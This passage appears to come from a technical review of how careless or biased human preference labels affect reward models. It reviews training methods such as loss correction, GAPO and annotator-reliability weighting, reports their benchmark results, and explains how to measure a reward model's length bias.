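Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this effect as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but do not show that it exists in any preference dataset. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and that much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses. Bing's judges scored pages differently at different times of day, but they were rating search results, and the cause was unclear.

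The paper sets out five testable predictions and a pilot study of publicly available chatbots. One proposed sign of the bias is an unusually intense style of emotional support, measured by features such as how early and how strongly a response validates the user's feelings. Finding this style would not show what caused it, since a developer might have trained for it deliberately. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only the companies have, and public datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks.

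A labelling project is better placed to test the idea, because it could show the same pairs to randomly chosen annotators near the start and end of a shift, with the sides randomised, and compare their choices. If the soothing response wins 50% of the early comparisons and 60% of the late ones, that is direct evidence that annotators favour it more late in a shift.

### Training methods for noisy preferences

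Several recent papers propose ways to train on preference data that contains errors. Their tests used different kinds of labels, but none used labels known to be careless. In the table, "real labels" means the original labels with no errors added.

| Remedy | Random flips | Flips tied to length | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaving out labels that contradict similar responses | Yes | No | No |
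| Giving unstable pairs less weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighting by annotator reliability | No | No | Yes |
| Removing choices made with low confidence | No | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues correct the loss for an assumed flip rate. Apart from a constant, their loss is the forward correction for classifiers applied to pairs. If η is the assumed flip rate, training aims for this preference:

corrected share = (recorded share − η) / (1 − 2η)

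If 20% of annotators choose at random, η is 0.1. The corrected share is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 90%, which is the true share.

The same correction makes the length bias worse. The recorded 54% becomes 55%, and the reward for length rises from 0.16 to 0.20. If the project assumed a flip rate of 40%, the corrected share would be 70% and the reward about 0.85. Wang and colleagues advise setting the assumed rate high enough to cover any likely noise. They prove this is safe if every pair has a certain winner, but a high assumed rate is unsafe for close calls, where a small bias can decide the recorded winner.

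They tested the method by using each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, then asking GPT-5 to compare that response with the chatbot's usual one. On two human-labelled datasets with 40% of the labels flipped at random, the corrected loss raised the win rate by 3 to 14 percentage points. On the original labels, it raised the win rate by 0.2 to 4.2 points. The original labels probably contain some careless choices, but nobody knows how much of that gain came from handling them better.

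Pan and colleagues instead leave out the labels that most contradict those of similar responses. To test this, they converted ratings from three datasets into two classes and flipped training labels at fixed rates. With 20% flipped, their method explained 31% of the variation in the HelpSteer test labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models also gave somewhat safer answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern, as they would if most annotators took the same shortcut on long responses.

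*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) is the exception in the table because it tested label flips that depended on response length. Its method, GAPO, makes a small change to the model's parameters that weakens its preferences across a batch of pairs, then gives less weight in training to the pairs whose preference weakens most. The researchers trained a small model on HH-RLHF and flipped labels either at random or in a way that favoured shorter responses. The table shows how often each method preferred the right response in the test set. Dr. DPO is an earlier method for noisy preferences.

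| Training labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added flips | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20% flipped at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 20% flipped, tied to length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40% flipped at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 40% flipped, tied to length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO lost about 2 points when the flips were random and 8.5 when they were related to length. Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO under random flips but worse than chance under length-related ones. A test with random flips is therefore a poor guide to how a method will handle annotators who share a shortcut. Even GAPO had no advantage over ordinary DPO when 40% of the labels favoured shorter responses.

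GAPO also does not identify wrong labels reliably. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

If several annotators judge each pair, a project can give reliable annotators more influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Dawid and Skene's model with three labels: A is better, B is better, or they tie. An annotator's reliability is their chance of giving the correct label, averaged across the three labels. The method drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

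This should catch some default responses. If the sides are random, someone who always clicks left is right about half the time whichever response is better, and never right when there is a tie, for an average of (50% + 50% + 0%) / 3, or 33%. Someone who always clicks "tie" also scores 33%. But an annotator who always picks the longer response may look reliable if most colleagues usually pick it too.

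Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and identifies its 227 annotators. The method raised a DPO-trained chatbot's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. It also improved results on many of the tests with HelpSteer2. That dataset does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the list as if it belonged to one person. Because many annotators shared just six positions, these gains cannot show that the method found careless individuals. In MultiPref, most of the annotators with the lowest scores had labelled very few pairs, so their scores were unreliable.

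Another approach is to collect graded preferences, where annotators say how much better one response is than the other. A project could treat "slightly better" as a 60% preference and "much better" as 90%, so that close calls have less effect on training. But annotators can also pick a grade by default. If responses are randomly assigned to sides, an annotator who always rates the left one "slightly better" does limited damage, while one who always rates it "much better" does more.

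The closest test of carelessness in these papers uses annotators' stated confidence. When Huang and colleagues removed the least confident choices from MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 35.6% to 36.1%, and the unadjusted win rate fell slightly. This filter can miss careless choices, because a person who clicks without reading can still report high confidence.

A project can measure its reward model's length bias directly, whatever method it uses. Careful annotators could find 400 pairs in which the responses are equally good but one is much longer. A reward model that had learned the bias in the earlier example would score the longer responses 0.16 higher on average. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.1, so the bias would be detectable. The project should look at the average difference as well as how often the longer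 response wins, because even a very small bias can decide every comparison between responses that are otherwise equal.
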